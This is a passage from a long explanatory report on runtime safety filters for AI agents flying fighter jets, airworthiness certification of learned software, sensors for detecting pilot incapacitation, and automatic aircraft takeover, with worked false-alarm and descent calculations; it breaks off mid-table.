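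Passing all 14 tests is a good result for a new method, but if these had been 14 identical trials, the true failure rate could still be almost one in five. The rest of the confidence has to come from the proof, which applies to a simplified aircraft. The model treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and doesn't control airspeed, and the backup turn assumes that the jet is upright.

If the jet in the example begins its turn with no margin left, a 30-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the fence would carry it nearly 600 metres over the line in the 20 seconds or so it takes to stop approaching. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and a slower aircraft may be unable to hold a 2 g turn. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack to prevent this.

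A human flew all of these tests. Guardrails can filter an AI agent's commands in the same way, and the proof would still apply. An agent trained without the filter might perform worse, though, because the aircraft would stop following its commands near a limit. Engineers could reduce this problem by including the filter in training.

In the HAVE HOLIDAYS test programme in April 2026, the X-62A carried an autonomous agent from an outside developer, along with stronger safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. Kohler describes this as a test of how well the parts worked together and doesn't say how often the rules intervened. The programme therefore shows that the Air Force wants such limits on its agents, but not yet how well they work.

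### How airworthiness authorities treat learned software

Air forces, not civil regulators, approve fighters, and they can accept more risk, especially in tests. Still, the US and European civil regulators have explained in detail why learned software is hard to approve, and the technical problem is the same in a fighter.

Developers of ordinary flight software follow the DO-178C standard. They write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test the software. How thoroughly they do this depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

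The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that nobody can trace a neural network's thousands of learned weights back to individual requirements. A standard measure of test quality, how much of the code the tests exercise, also fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part in every calculation, so one test case can reach 100%.

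The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A developer can test a fixed version before it flies, and must test again after each update. Learning AI could change for the worse after approval, so the FAA treats it as a subject for research.

The agency is starting with uses in which a mistake does little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describe a Collins system that uses a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore its advice, so it falls under level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough to approve it. A mistake by an agent controlling a fighter with an unconscious pilot aboard could do far more harm.

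Europe has begun with general rules rather than individual projects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) at first planned to accept only software trained by offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. It also excluded levels A and B, the assurance levels for software whose failure would have the most severe consequences. The agents that have flown dogfights would have met neither condition, because they learned by reinforcement and a mistake could destroy the aircraft.

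In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning for the first time and also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September, EASA (2026) defined advanced automation, the highest of its AI levels, as operation with little or no human intervention in real time. Software that flew for an incapacitated pilot would be at this level.

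Guidance is not yet binding law. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and they exclude reinforcement learning for now. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the rules to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward this.

Industry is writing a shared standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on A and B. August 2025 slides from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development.

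Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and covers too little about how the finished network behaves. The agency wants measurements, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For a fighter agent, the second measurement could reveal, for example, that a one-metre error in an opponent's position turns a climb into a dive.

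Research has gone further than the rules. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a study sponsored by the US transport department, applies a method called Overarching Properties to a learned system at level A. Developers using this method argue that a system has the right purpose, fulfils it correctly and does no unacceptable harm in other ways. The FAA considers the last of these the hardest to show for AI. The study isn't FAA policy. According to the roadmap's 2024 estimate, agreed methods for such critical systems might be possible in three to five years.

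### Could a filter make an agent certifiable?

With runtime assurance, engineers could certify the filter to the highest level and treat the agent as a part that is allowed to fail. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command once in 100 flight hours, and the filter fails to stop one such command in 10 million. A dangerous command would then get through once in a billion flight hours. That is roughly the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, and no test programme could show that the agent alone meets it.

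The calculation assumes that the filter fails independently of the agent. If both get their altitude readings from the same faulty sensor, the agent will dive too low exactly when the filter can't detect it. In the worst case, the filter offers no protection, and the rate returns to one in 100 hours.

Regulators have not accepted the shortcut as a general rule. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, European regulators do not treat a learned component more leniently just because it is part of a larger system. The FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and asks whether developers designed the monitoring model correctly, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety.

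Guardrails answers the last question. Its backup only turns the jet round, which keeps it from crossing the fence but is useless for intercepting an enemy. The other two questions are harder. A fighter's filter would have to work at every speed and weight, with damage, and with missiles under only one wing, whereas the X-62A tests covered one aircraft in chosen conditions.

### What the proof leaves out

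The proof for Guardrails shows that the aircraft will stay inside the safe set if the flight begins there, the model matches the aircraft and the measurements are correct. This is stronger than a test result because it covers every command an agent could give, including those nobody thought to test. But each of the three conditions can fail in flight.

If a new radio mast is missing from the terrain data, for example, the filter will approve a path through it. A sensor can also give a plausible but false value. Most altimeters calculate height from air pressure, and a pressure setting that is 20 hectopascals too high makes an aircraft appear about 550 feet higher than it is. The filter would then let the jet descend to about 550 feet below the floor. Wrong data also caused the YFQ-42A crash, in which conventional software used an incorrect weight and centre of gravity.

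Comparing several independent sensors can catch some of these errors. For instance, a radar altimeter would show that the ground was closer than expected. Engineers can also design the warning to account for uncertainty. In a test flight, they may not know the aircraft well enough to predict its path exactly, so *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate an alarm that gives the pilot time to abort. Such an alarm might miss no more than one dangerous manoeuvre in twenty, provided the real aircraft behaves like the simulated ones.

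These filters can't assess tactics, however good their data. An agent could fly straight and level in front of an enemy fighter without breaking any limit on altitude, position or load factor. A filter could also cause the loss of the aircraft by blocking its only escape from a missile, such as a dive below the altitude floor or a 7 g turn when the limit is 4 g. Commanders could relax the limits in combat, but the filter would then protect the aircraft less. The 4 g limit would also be most useful when nobody on board could tense their muscles against the load.

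Guardrails takes no measurements of the pilot, so it would respond to one slumped onto the stick the same way it responded to the test pilot who pushed the stick on purpose. It would keep the jet away from the floor and the fence for as long as its assumptions held and the fuel lasted. Whenever the stick's commands became safe again, it would return control to the unconscious pilot.

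## How an aircraft could detect that its pilot is incapacitated

Unlike Auto GCAS and Guardrails, software meant to keep control and fly home would first have to establish that the pilot is incapacitated. AGARD (1990), a NATO research body, was already envisaging support systems for partly or wholly incapacitated fighter pilots. Incapacitation is still hard to detect. *EEG as a neural measure of hypoxia-related impairment* (Otto, Borden and colleagues, 2025) reports that no cockpit sensor can reliably detect impairment from low oxygen.

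### Causes of incapacitation

The main causes differ in how fast they start and how long they last.

| Cause | Onset | Duration | Frequency in military flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) | About 6 to 10 seconds of high g | About 10 seconds unconscious, then confusion | 25.9 per million US Air Force sorties, 1982–2002 |
| Low oxygen | 3 to 5 minutes at 25,000 feet, 15 to 20 seconds at 40,000 | Until oxygen returns, with slowed reactions afterwards | 221 cases in US Air Force cabin-pressure failures, 1981–2003 |
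| Disorientation | Sudden, or too gradual to notice | Until the pilot regains a correct sense of direction | 20% of the US Air Force's most serious accidents, 1991–2000 |
| Injury | Instant, or minutes if the pilot is bleeding | Often the rest of the flight | Depends on enemy fire |
| Sudden illness | Seconds for cardiac arrest, longer for stomach illness | Often the rest of the flight | Best known from airline pilots |

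The G-LOC rate comes from *Analysis of mission and aircraft factors in G-induced loss of consciousness*, which covers 559 events. In aircraft with one person aboard, 30% of the events ended in a crash, compared with 0.6% in trainers and other two-seat aircraft. Underreporting may explain some of this gap, because a pilot flying alone may not remember a short blackout that ended harmlessly. But a fiftyfold difference is hard to explain without the second person, who can notice the blackout and take the controls, as software would have to do in a single-seat aircraft.

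Surveys suggest that many blackouts do not appear in accident statistics. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 809 British military aircrew in which 14.8% had lost consciousness under g at least once and 32.2% had almost done so. Only about a third of those invited replied, and people who had blacked out may have been more likely to reply.

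Low oxygen is hard for pilots to notice, because it impairs the judgement they need to recognise it and can make them feel euphoric. *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation* (Shaw, Cabre and Gant, 2021) describes an experiment in which more than 20% of participants took no emergency action when they were short of oxygen, and 17% took emergency action when they weren't. Experienced Hawk pilots still flew a simulator worse than normal ten minutes after their oxygen was restored.

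The evidence on illness comes mostly from civil aviation. In surveys from 1968 and 1988, stomach illness accounted for 75% of the incapacitations that pilots reported, according to *Pilot Medical Monitoring*, a review for the FAA by Reston, Vasquez and colleagues (2022). Cardiac arrest is much rarer but stops the brain's electrical activity within 30 seconds. Fighter pilots are usually younger than airline captains, so these proportions may not apply to them.

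### The course of a blackout

The brain keeps working for a few seconds after its blood supply stops. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* reports that 74 people lost consciousness an average of six to seven seconds after researchers cut off the flow with a pressure cuff round the neck. It also gives an average of 9.7 seconds for people in a centrifuge whose load factor rose quickly above 5 g. In March 2019, a student flying an F-15C over Oregon passed out about six seconds into a turn, according to Popular Science's *A pilot passed out while flying an F-15 over Oregon*.

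*The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* (Whinnery, Forster and Rogers, 2014) analysed 760 centrifuge blackouts. People were unconscious for between 1 and 38 seconds, with an average of 10.4 seconds. The average was 8.3 seconds when the centrifuge slowed by at least 1 g per second and 13.6 seconds when it slowed by less than 0.5 g per second. Software that takes over after a blackout should therefore reduce the load factor quickly if the aircraft is high enough, because a 5 g recovery pull saves the aircraft but probably delays the pilot's waking.

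A pilot who loses consciousness under high g-forces remains incapacitated for a time after waking. *Considerations on Aircraft Autorecovery Based on +Gz-Induced Loss of Consciousness* (Whinnery, 1988) used typical figures of 12 seconds unconscious and another 12 seconds awake but unable to function properly. In those 24 seconds, a jet in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second would lose 3,000 metres of height.

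A pilot can also be impaired without passing out. TBICoE (2025), the US military's centre for brain injury, lists confusion, apathy, a dreamlike state and a poor response to sounds among the effects pilots report after high g. Such a pilot has open eyes and a normal pulse, but may not react to a spoken warning.

### Conscious but wrong

A disoriented pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. Some pilots realise this and can trust their instruments or have the aircraft level itself. Others realise it but cannot overcome the sensation. Disorientation is most dangerous when the pilot doesn't notice it.

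The inner ear responds in the same way to forward acceleration and to a tilt of the head. If a jet's nose is below the horizon by an angle θ, the pilot can feel level when

forward acceleration = 9.81 × sin θ

A jet gaining speed at 2 metres per second every second can feel level to its pilot while its nose points 12 degrees down. A pilot looking outside in daylight would see the horizon and correct the error, but one studying a map display might not notice it.

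Even experienced pilots can become disoriented. Matthew LaCourse, who had served in the Air Force for more than 22 years, died in an F-16 after misjudging its bank, pitch and position during intercept training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash*. Designers also can't rely on a disoriented pilot to eject in time. The Accident Investigation Board's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* on another fatal F-16 crash, in January 2013, concluded that the disoriented pilot misjudged the imminent need to eject.

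*Orientation and disorientation in aviation* reports that the rate of disorientation-related accidents barely fell, from 1.7 per 100,000 fast-jet flying hours in 1983–1992 to 1.6 in the following decade, while the rate for all accidents fell from 7.0 to 5.8.

Medical sensors are of little use here, because the pilot is conscious, moves the controls and will answer "yes" to a prompt asking if everything is all right. The best evidence is a mismatch between what the aircraft is doing and what the pilot intends. A steep dive at night with no target nearby is suspicious, but the same dive towards a target may be an attack. The software needs the mission plan to tell them apart, but pilots often depart from the plan for good reasons.

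Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project combined the plan with data on the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 paper on the project, Taylor, Brown and Dickson argued that such a system could prevent the consequences of disorientation and save the 60 lives lost to it in US Air Force accidents over a decade. Preventing all of those deaths would require the system to recognise every case in time and the pilot to accept its correction. A pilot who feels level may well think the software is wrong. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by acting only when the ground is close, whatever the pilot believes.

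### Signs in the pilot's behaviour

The easiest signal to monitor is a lack of movement on the stick and throttle. Instructors in South Korean centrifuge training treated letting go of the stick as a sign of G-LOC, according to *Physical Condition Does Not Affect Gravity-Induced Loss of Consciousness*. The signal is weakest when an autopilot or AI agent is flying, because a healthy pilot may then leave the controls alone for minutes. An unconscious pilot may also slump onto the stick and appear to be flying.

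Asking the pilot a question is more direct. Airline crews suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, and an aircraft could apply the same rule by playing a voice message and having the pilot press a button to reply. Reston and colleagues warn that repeated prompts add to a pilot's workload. A pilot may also fail to answer because the radio has failed or because they are busy.

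Cameras could track the pilot's head and eyes. In the centrifuge experiments, at least two investigators checked each video for limp muscles, a fixed stare and a blank expression, and their timings of when consciousness was lost and regained agreed to within a second. But they could replay the video in slow motion, and a fighter pilot's visor and oxygen mask hide most of the face. Seat sensors would help even less, because the shoulder straps nearly always held the unconscious person's torso upright, although the head usually dropped.

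### Signals from the body

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Shaw and colleagues note that its readings are usually within 3 to 4 percentage points of a direct blood test at normal oxygen levels, but become unreliable below about 70 to 80%. The device matters most in this range, because Hawk pilots in one study first recognised their own low oxygen at about 75%. A later simulator study, *Hyperventilation and Hypoxia Hangover During Normobaric Hypoxia Training in Hawk Simulator*, measured blood oxygen at the foreheads of 15 pilots in full flight gear. A flight surgeon monitored the readings, but in a single-seat fighter software would have to do this.

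An oximeter could miss G-LOC altogether, because the blood may contain plenty of oxygen without reaching the brain. Near-infrared sensors on the forehead measure oxygen in the brain itself. Wang and colleagues report two attempts to predict G-LOC with them in centrifuges:

- A formula using brain oxygen and body mass index caught 67.6% of blackouts and correctly cleared 81.4% of the people who stayed conscious. It needed the lowest oxygen reading from the run, so it may give little or no warning.
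- A machine-learning model tested on 124 students was right about 64 to 65% of the time, using data from the first 2.5 seconds of high g.

Both results are too weak to justify taking an aircraft away from its pilot. Muscle sensors may give an earlier sign. In centrifuge experiments, activity in the calf muscles, which pilots tense against high g, dropped about three seconds before G-LOC. Wang and colleagues say that researchers still lack full figures for missed blackouts and false warnings.

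Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) measure brain activity directly. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) reports that EEG detected human errors with 87.8% accuracy in flight, even during complex manoeuvres. This is evidence that the sensor works in the air, but it doesn't show that EEG can detect incapacitation, because a pilot who makes an error is usually still fit to fly. Otto and colleagues found that when oxygen is low, alpha brain waves become stronger if the eyes are open and weaker if they are closed. Software would therefore have to detect whether the pilot's eyes were open. The response also varies widely between people.

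Heart signals are easier to record. In *Monitoring military pilots with textile sensors*, Renz, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put a fabric chest belt on ten Swiss trainee pilots. The heart signal was usable 93.4% of the time in an altitude chamber and 90.4% in a centrifuge. Heart rate rose by a third during the first period of low oxygen, but effort and fear also raise it, so it can't identify incapacitation by itself.

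The belt was less successful at measuring breathing. In the altitude chamber, the researchers excluded five of the ten trainees because their signals were so poor, and could use 70.7% of the data from the rest. In the centrifuge, they excluded one trainee and could use 81.3% of the remaining data. Pressure and gas sensors in the oxygen mask might do better, since every breath passes through it. But even good breathing data could be hard to interpret, because pilots deliberately change their breathing under high g, and someone who has fainted may go on breathing normally.

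The US Air Force has combined several of these sensors in a system that measures breathing rate, breathing effort and other signals, and analyses them on board (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Integrated Cockpit Sensing*, 2022). The system finished flight tests in 2024 (Sampson, *US Air Force flight tests pilot physiological monitoring system*, 2024). The tests show that pilots can carry such equipment in the air, but not that software can safely act on the readings.

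Laboratory results may also overstate how accurate the software would be in flight. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, point out that most earlier studies of workload and stress used simulators and tested their software on people whose data had also trained it. Such software may have learned the habits of particular pilots and may do worse with a new one.

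### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even an accurate detector will usually be wrong if the event it looks for is rare. Assume that a pilot becomes incapacitated once in 100,000 flight hours and that the detector gives one false alarm every 1,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, it produces

100,000 / 1,000 = 100 false alarms

and at most one real alarm. The chance that any given alarm is real is then 1 in 101, or about 1%.

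The assumed rate of incapacitation is realistic. If an average sortie lasts 1.3 hours, the Air Force's G-LOC figure equals about two cases per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, there would still be 50 false alarms for each real one.

The assumed false-alarm rate is optimistic. The brain-oxygen formula wrongly flagged 18.6% of the people who stayed conscious. If it wrongly flagged the same share of hard turns in flight, a pilot making ten such turns an hour would get nearly two false alarms an hour.

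Engineers can reduce false alarms by turning the detector on only when G-LOC is likely. If it were on for three minutes in each hour, during and just after hard turns, and false alarms were spread evenly over the flight, there would be five false alarms for each real one instead of 100. The reduction would probably be smaller, because false alarms are likely to cluster in hard turns, when sensors slip and muscles interfere with the signals. The detector would also miss a pilot who ran short of oxygen in level flight.

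### Warn, ask, wait, take over

A staged response prompts the pilot before the aircraft takes over, which gives a fit pilot time to correct a false alarm. If there are 100 false alarms for each real emergency, and fit pilots answer 99 out of 100 prompts in time, the aircraft takes over unnecessarily once for each real emergency. For the other 99 false alarms, the pilot only has to press a button.

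Whinnery's 1988 proposal used stages and needed no sensors on the pilot. A timer starts when the load factor passes a set level, for example 3.2 g, and runs while the g stays high:

- At 5 seconds, a light warns the pilot to ease the turn.
- At about 7 seconds, a pilot without protection against g would lose consciousness.
- At 10 seconds, a sound warns that the aircraft is about to take control.
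- At 12 seconds, the aircraft takes control unless the pilot has cancelled.

A pilot who strains properly against high g can stay conscious and would have to keep cancelling the takeover. In the air combat Whinnery examined, a 3.2 g trigger produced six warning lights and two takeover warnings. A 5 g trigger produced four lights and no takeover warnings, and a 6 g trigger produced neither. But most blackouts in flight happened between 5 and 7 g, and some at only 4 g. A trigger set high enough to avoid interrupting conscious pilots would therefore miss many blackouts.

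Whinnery suggested letting the pilot cancel the takeover by moving the stick, but warned that the pilot could do this while still unconscious. Unconscious people's arms often jerk in the last four seconds before they wake. In this sequence, the jerks would come between about 15 and 19 seconds, after the aircraft has taken over, and could switch the software off. The pilot would then wake but remain confused until about 31 seconds. It would be safer for the aircraft to ignore the stick until the pilot had completed a short deliberate task, such as pressing a button and then answering a question.

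How long the aircraft should wait before returning control depends on the cause of the incapacitation. Half a minute may be enough after G-LOC, but not after low oxygen. For airliners, Reston and colleagues assume that an incapacitated pilot does no more flying on that trip. This rule is sensible when another pilot is aboard, but a fighter pilot who fainted for ten seconds may still be the best person to deal with an enemy.

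Waiting uses up height. The longest safe wait is

(height − height lost in the pull-out) / rate of descent

The jet in the 30-degree dive descends at 125 metres per second and needs 210 metres to pull out. The software can wait 22 seconds before taking control if the jet is at 3,000 metres, about 6 seconds at 1,000 metres, and only 2 seconds at 500 metres. Whinnery's sequence takes control about 5 seconds after the blackout, which is too late at 500 metres. The software could shorten the countdown as the jet gets lower, eventually to zero.

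Even an aircraft in level flight can hit the ground before the staged takeover has time to recover it. Suppose a pilot passes out in a level turn at 80 degrees of bank, and the load factor drops to 1 g when they let go of the stick. The upward part of the lift then supports only 17% of the aircraft's weight, and the jet falls about 100 metres in the next five seconds. A fighter turning 100 metres above the ground would crash just as the staged takeover began. Whinnery therefore also wanted automatic recovery that did not depend on the pilot's condition, a role that Auto GCAS now fills.

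### Taking over too early or too late

The software has to act without knowing for certain whether the pilot is fit. Let A be the reduction in the chance of a crash if the software takes over from an incapacitated pilot, and B the added chance of losing the aircraft if it takes over from a fit one. Taking over reduces the expected losses if the probability that the pilot is incapacitated is greater than

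B / (A + B)

One estimate of A is 30%, the share of single-seat G-LOC events that ended in a crash. That is probably too high today, because those crashes happened before Auto GCAS entered service. In training, a mistaken takeover might destroy the aircraft one time in 10,000, which gives a threshold of 0.03%. In combat, it might interrupt the escape from a missile. If one in ten mistaken takeovers led to a loss, the threshold would be 25%.

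Under the earlier assumptions, an alarm by itself means a 1% chance that the pilot is incapacitated. This is enough to justify a takeover in training but far too little in combat. If the pilot also fails to answer a prompt that fit pilots answer 99% of the time, the probability rises to about 50%, and the software should take over in combat too.

However, a pilot under attack may be too busy to answer. If fit pilots in combat answer only 90% of prompts, ten fit pilots stay silent for every unconscious one. The probability that a silent pilot is unconscious is then 9%, which is below the combat threshold. Pilots in combat are therefore the most likely to cause a mistaken takeover by ignoring the prompt, and they are also the ones it would endanger most. A commander could allow a longer countdown in combat, but this would save fewer unconscious pilots.

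The calculation for training doesn't account for how pilots would react. Few aircraft might be lost even with a hundred unnecessary takeovers for each rescue, but pilots would soon turn the system off. This is a good reason for the system to ask the pilot first whenever the aircraft is high enough to wait for a reply.

### Pilots' objections to monitoring

Taylor and colleagues report that pilots cautiously accepted the idea of a "safety net". They doubted its reliability and its usefulness in combat, and overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". In response, the project let pilots agree in advance which tasks the software could take over and when. A pilot who sets these rules before take-off is using their authority, much as a patient does by consenting to surgery before the anaesthetic. This is a good solution for unconsciousness but works less well for disorientation, because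 a disoriented pilot is awake and may sincerely withdraw consent.

Pilots also have to wear the equipment. Whinnery thought that extra sensors might be impractical or unacceptable in air combat even if they worked, so the 1988 proposal relied on the load factor alone. Fabric sensors built into clothing weaken this objection, but the Swiss breathing data suggest that more comfortable sensors can produce a worse signal.

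Privacy may be harder to settle. *Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring* (2026) recommends sharing pilots' vital signs with all levels of the chain of command during a mission. A commander who saw that a pilot was exhausted could send them home. But a pilot who fears that an abnormal heartbeat will end their career has a reason to wear the sensor loosely or leave it off. The aircraft needs only a few seconds of data to detect a blackout, and could process the data on board and then delete it. Reston and colleagues suggest that monitoring could also allow some people to fly with medical conditions that now disqualify them.

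## What an aircraft does after it takes over from an incapacitated pilot

Software that takes over from an incapacitated pilot may have to fly the aircraft for half an hour or more. Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, so it needs no plan for that. A longer takeover could involve a failed oxygen supply, a nearby enemy, live weapons and a landing. In August 2026 a Chinese fighter design institute proposed software for such a longer takeover.

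### The Shenyang proposal

Zhang Dong and colleagues at the Shenyang Aircraft Design and Research Institute published their paper in the Chinese journal *Aircraft Design*. According to 劉 (2026), in *中國六代機3大黑科技領先美國*, flight control software would take partial control when the pilot loses consciousness, cannot operate the aircraft or has an extreme workload. It would keep the aircraft in stable flight and might even continue the mission. The Russian state outlet RT's *Este es el salto de China hacia la guerra aérea del futuro* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report on the paper, describes the more modest aim of keeping the aircraft within its safety limits.

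Workload is a more questionable reason for a takeover than unconsciousness. An overloaded pilot is awake, and the army aviators in Vogl's experiment understood their situation less well after forced handovers than after voluntary ones. The paper also seems to allow for voluntary handovers. InternetUA's *Зможе сам літати та керувати роєм дронів* (2026) mentions a system that would let pilots hand over the aircraft themselves at critical moments.

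According to RT, the researchers warn that learned algorithms are hard to verify and can behave unpredictably in extreme situations, so they divide the software into layers. Deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, would keep the aircraft stable, move the control surfaces and enforce the flight limits. AI would mainly plan tactics, improve routes and coordinate aircraft.

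This division works well when the pilot is unconscious, because engineers already know how to certify the kind of program that keeps the pilot alive from one second to the next. It is incomplete, though, because the deterministic layer also needs a simple route home in case the AI fails.

An enemy may well be jamming satellite navigation, so the paper proposes replacing it with a combination of quantum navigation, cameras, measurements of the Earth's magnetic field and terrain recognition. After half an hour without correction, a good conventional inertial system is off by about 900 metres. That is accurate enough to find an airfield but not to land on a runway 45 metres wide. In the last minute before landing, cameras that recognise the runway would probably matter more than a better inertial system.

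Amprazis (2026), in *Το J-50 της Κίνας θα μπορούσε να πετάξει αυτόνομα και χωρίς GPS*, an article on a Greek technology site, says the paper proposes a "virtual leader" for the formation, with a drone taking over the lead if the pilot cannot continue. According to RT's similar summary, the system would name a new command node and redistribute tasks among the remaining aircraft.

None of this shows that a Chinese fighter can take over from an incapacitated pilot. The paper does not name the J-50 or confirm that any aircraft will carry the technology, as RT and InternetUA point out, and 劉 adds that the prototypes now flying do not necessarily have all of it. Some outlets missed this, including Sputnik, whose *中国造出"幽灵战机* (2026) said that the J-50 would have the system and could fly missions without a pilot. The mistake is easy to make because the Shenyang institute is widely thought to have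 helped design the J-50.

The conference notes for Zhang's *Multi-Domain Warfare Reshapes Air Combat Systems* describe a deputy chief designer who works on flight controls for both crewed fighters and uncrewed combat aircraft, and so is in a position to build what the paper describes. But RT's account mentions no test of the takeover, in simulation or in the air.

### Proposals elsewhere

The idea is old in the West. Whinnery's work on automatic recovery from G-LOC dates from 1988, and Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project included a "safety net" by 2002. Since then, the work closest to a complete takeover has mostly involved helicopters and airliners.

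In 2017 the American company Aurora Flight Sciences demonstrated a robotic co-pilot landing a simulated Boeing 737, as it would if the crew were incapacitated. Aurora built the robot for ALIAS, a DARPA programme to automate existing aircraft. In 2022, under the same programme, a Sikorsky Black Hawk helicopter flew for half an hour with nobody aboard. By January 2023, Airbus's DragonFly project had used an A350 airliner to test automatic diversion to another airport and automatic landing. These demonstrations are better evidence than the Shenyang paper that the steps can work together, but none of them involved an aircraft under fire.

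Fighter manufacturers and officials talk more about optional crewing than about takeover. Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, said of the planned American fighter that "we could always do something like an optionally crewed platform", as quoted in EurAsian Times' *After Pilotless F-35 Crash In 2023, Lockheed Hints That Fully Automated F-35*. A commander chooses an empty cockpit before take-off, whereas a takeover begins in flight with a pilot aboard. In EurAsian Times' *Despite Su-57 ‘Setback’, Russia Talks About 6th-Gen Fighters*, a Russian scientist says that a sixth-generation fighter would keep its pilot, while neural networks automated routine flight and combat functions. This would address the pilot's workload, which is only one of the two situations in the Chinese proposal.

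### The tasks in order

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, is the closest working example of the whole sequence. It can choose an airport and land there without a pilot. The table compares what crewed fighters can do with the closest evidence from other aircraft.

| Task | Status in crewed fighters | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilise the aircraft | Fielded, for dives towards the ground | Auto GCAS |
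| Descend if oxygen has failed | Proposed | Fielded in business jets |
| Leave the fight | Proposed, though AI missile evasion is flight-tested | Have Remy, against simulated missiles |
| Tell other aircraft | Proposed | Fielded in Garmin Autoland |
| Make weapons safe | Proposed as an automatic step | Pilots do it with a switch |
| Choose a base | Proposed | Fielded in Garmin Autoland |
| Land | Fielded on aircraft carriers, with an alert pilot | The QF-16 lands with nobody aboard |
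| Summon medical help | Proposed | Garmin Autoland's emergency calls |

### Jets that flew on by themselves

The aircraft first stabilises itself, and accidents show that a modern jet needs little help to do this. On 17 September 2023, a US Marine Corps pilot ejected from an F-35B over South Carolina. The jet flew on for more than 11 minutes and covered 64 nautical miles, at an average speed of just over 600 kilometres an hour. EurAsian Times attributes this to the autopilot, but the Marine Corps investigation it quotes credits the "stability provided by the F-35's advanced automatic flight-control systems".

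The difference matters for a takeover because stabilising software only smooths out disturbances around the aircraft's current flight path. The F-35B flew for 11 minutes after its pilot ejected because its path happened not to take it into the ground sooner. Had the pilot ejected in a steep dive, the same software would have held the jet steady in that dive until it hit the ground.

A Soviet MiG-23 flew much further. On 4 July 1989 its pilot ejected shortly after take-off from a base in Poland, believing the engine was failing. The engine recovered, and the fighter climbed away on autopilot. It crossed East Germany, West Germany and the Netherlands while two American F-15s followed it. After more than 900 kilometres it ran out of fuel and crashed into a house in Belgium, killing a young man.

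In February 1970, an American F-106 landed without its pilot, who had ejected after it went into a flat spin over Montana. The force of the ejection and the loss of the pilot and seat seem to have tipped the nose down far enough to end the spin. The jet then glided to a belly landing in a snowy field, and the Air Force repaired it and flew it again. The landing was a fluke, so a rescue system could not be designed around it.

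Takeover software therefore cannot rely on the aircraft's own stability alone. It should end any hard turn, level the wings, set a speed and choose a heading towards friendly territory. Setting the speed requires an auto-throttle, which a standard F-16 lacks.

### Descending when oxygen fails

Holding a steady flight path can be fatal. In October 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure on its way from Florida to Texas. Its autopilot kept it flying for nearly four hours, with everyone aboard incapacitated or dead, until the fuel ran out over South Dakota. Fighter pilots who flew alongside saw frost on the windows but could not help.

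Some business jets now descend without pilot input. If a Gulfstream with its autopilot on loses cabin pressure at very high altitude, it turns away from its route to avoid traffic below and descends to 15,000 feet, where most people stay conscious, though impaired.

For a fighter at 12,000 metres, the descent to 3,000 metres takes

9,000 / (250 × sin 30°) = 72 seconds

in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second. A pilot without oxygen at the starting height would be useless after about 15 to 20 seconds, and the brain may suffer lasting damage after a few minutes. There is time for this rescue, provided the aircraft does not spend much of it asking questions. The descent also has to stop above the terrain, which in some mountain ranges is itself too high for a sick pilot.

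In war, descending to a height where the pilot can breathe safely may bring the aircraft within range of shoulder-fired missiles, which reach roughly 3,500 to 4,500 metres. A jet also burns more fuel per kilometre in the denser air at low altitude. Levelling off at about 4,600 metres (15,000 feet) would be a reasonable compromise over enemy territory.

Restoring the pilot's oxygen would be better than descending. After a fatal crash in Alaska in 2010, the US Air Force fitted its F-22s with a backup oxygen supply that starts automatically. Such a supply might make the descent unnecessary, but it doesn't help if the pilot's mask has come off.

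### Leaving the fight

A gentle turn away from the enemy is safer for an unconscious pilot because it draws less blood from the brain, but it keeps the jet near the enemy for longer. These figures are for a level half-turn at 250 metres per second.

| Load factor | Time to reverse course | Distance gained by the enemy's side before the jet is flying across |
|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 46 seconds | 3.7 km |
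| 5 g | 16 seconds | 1.3 km |

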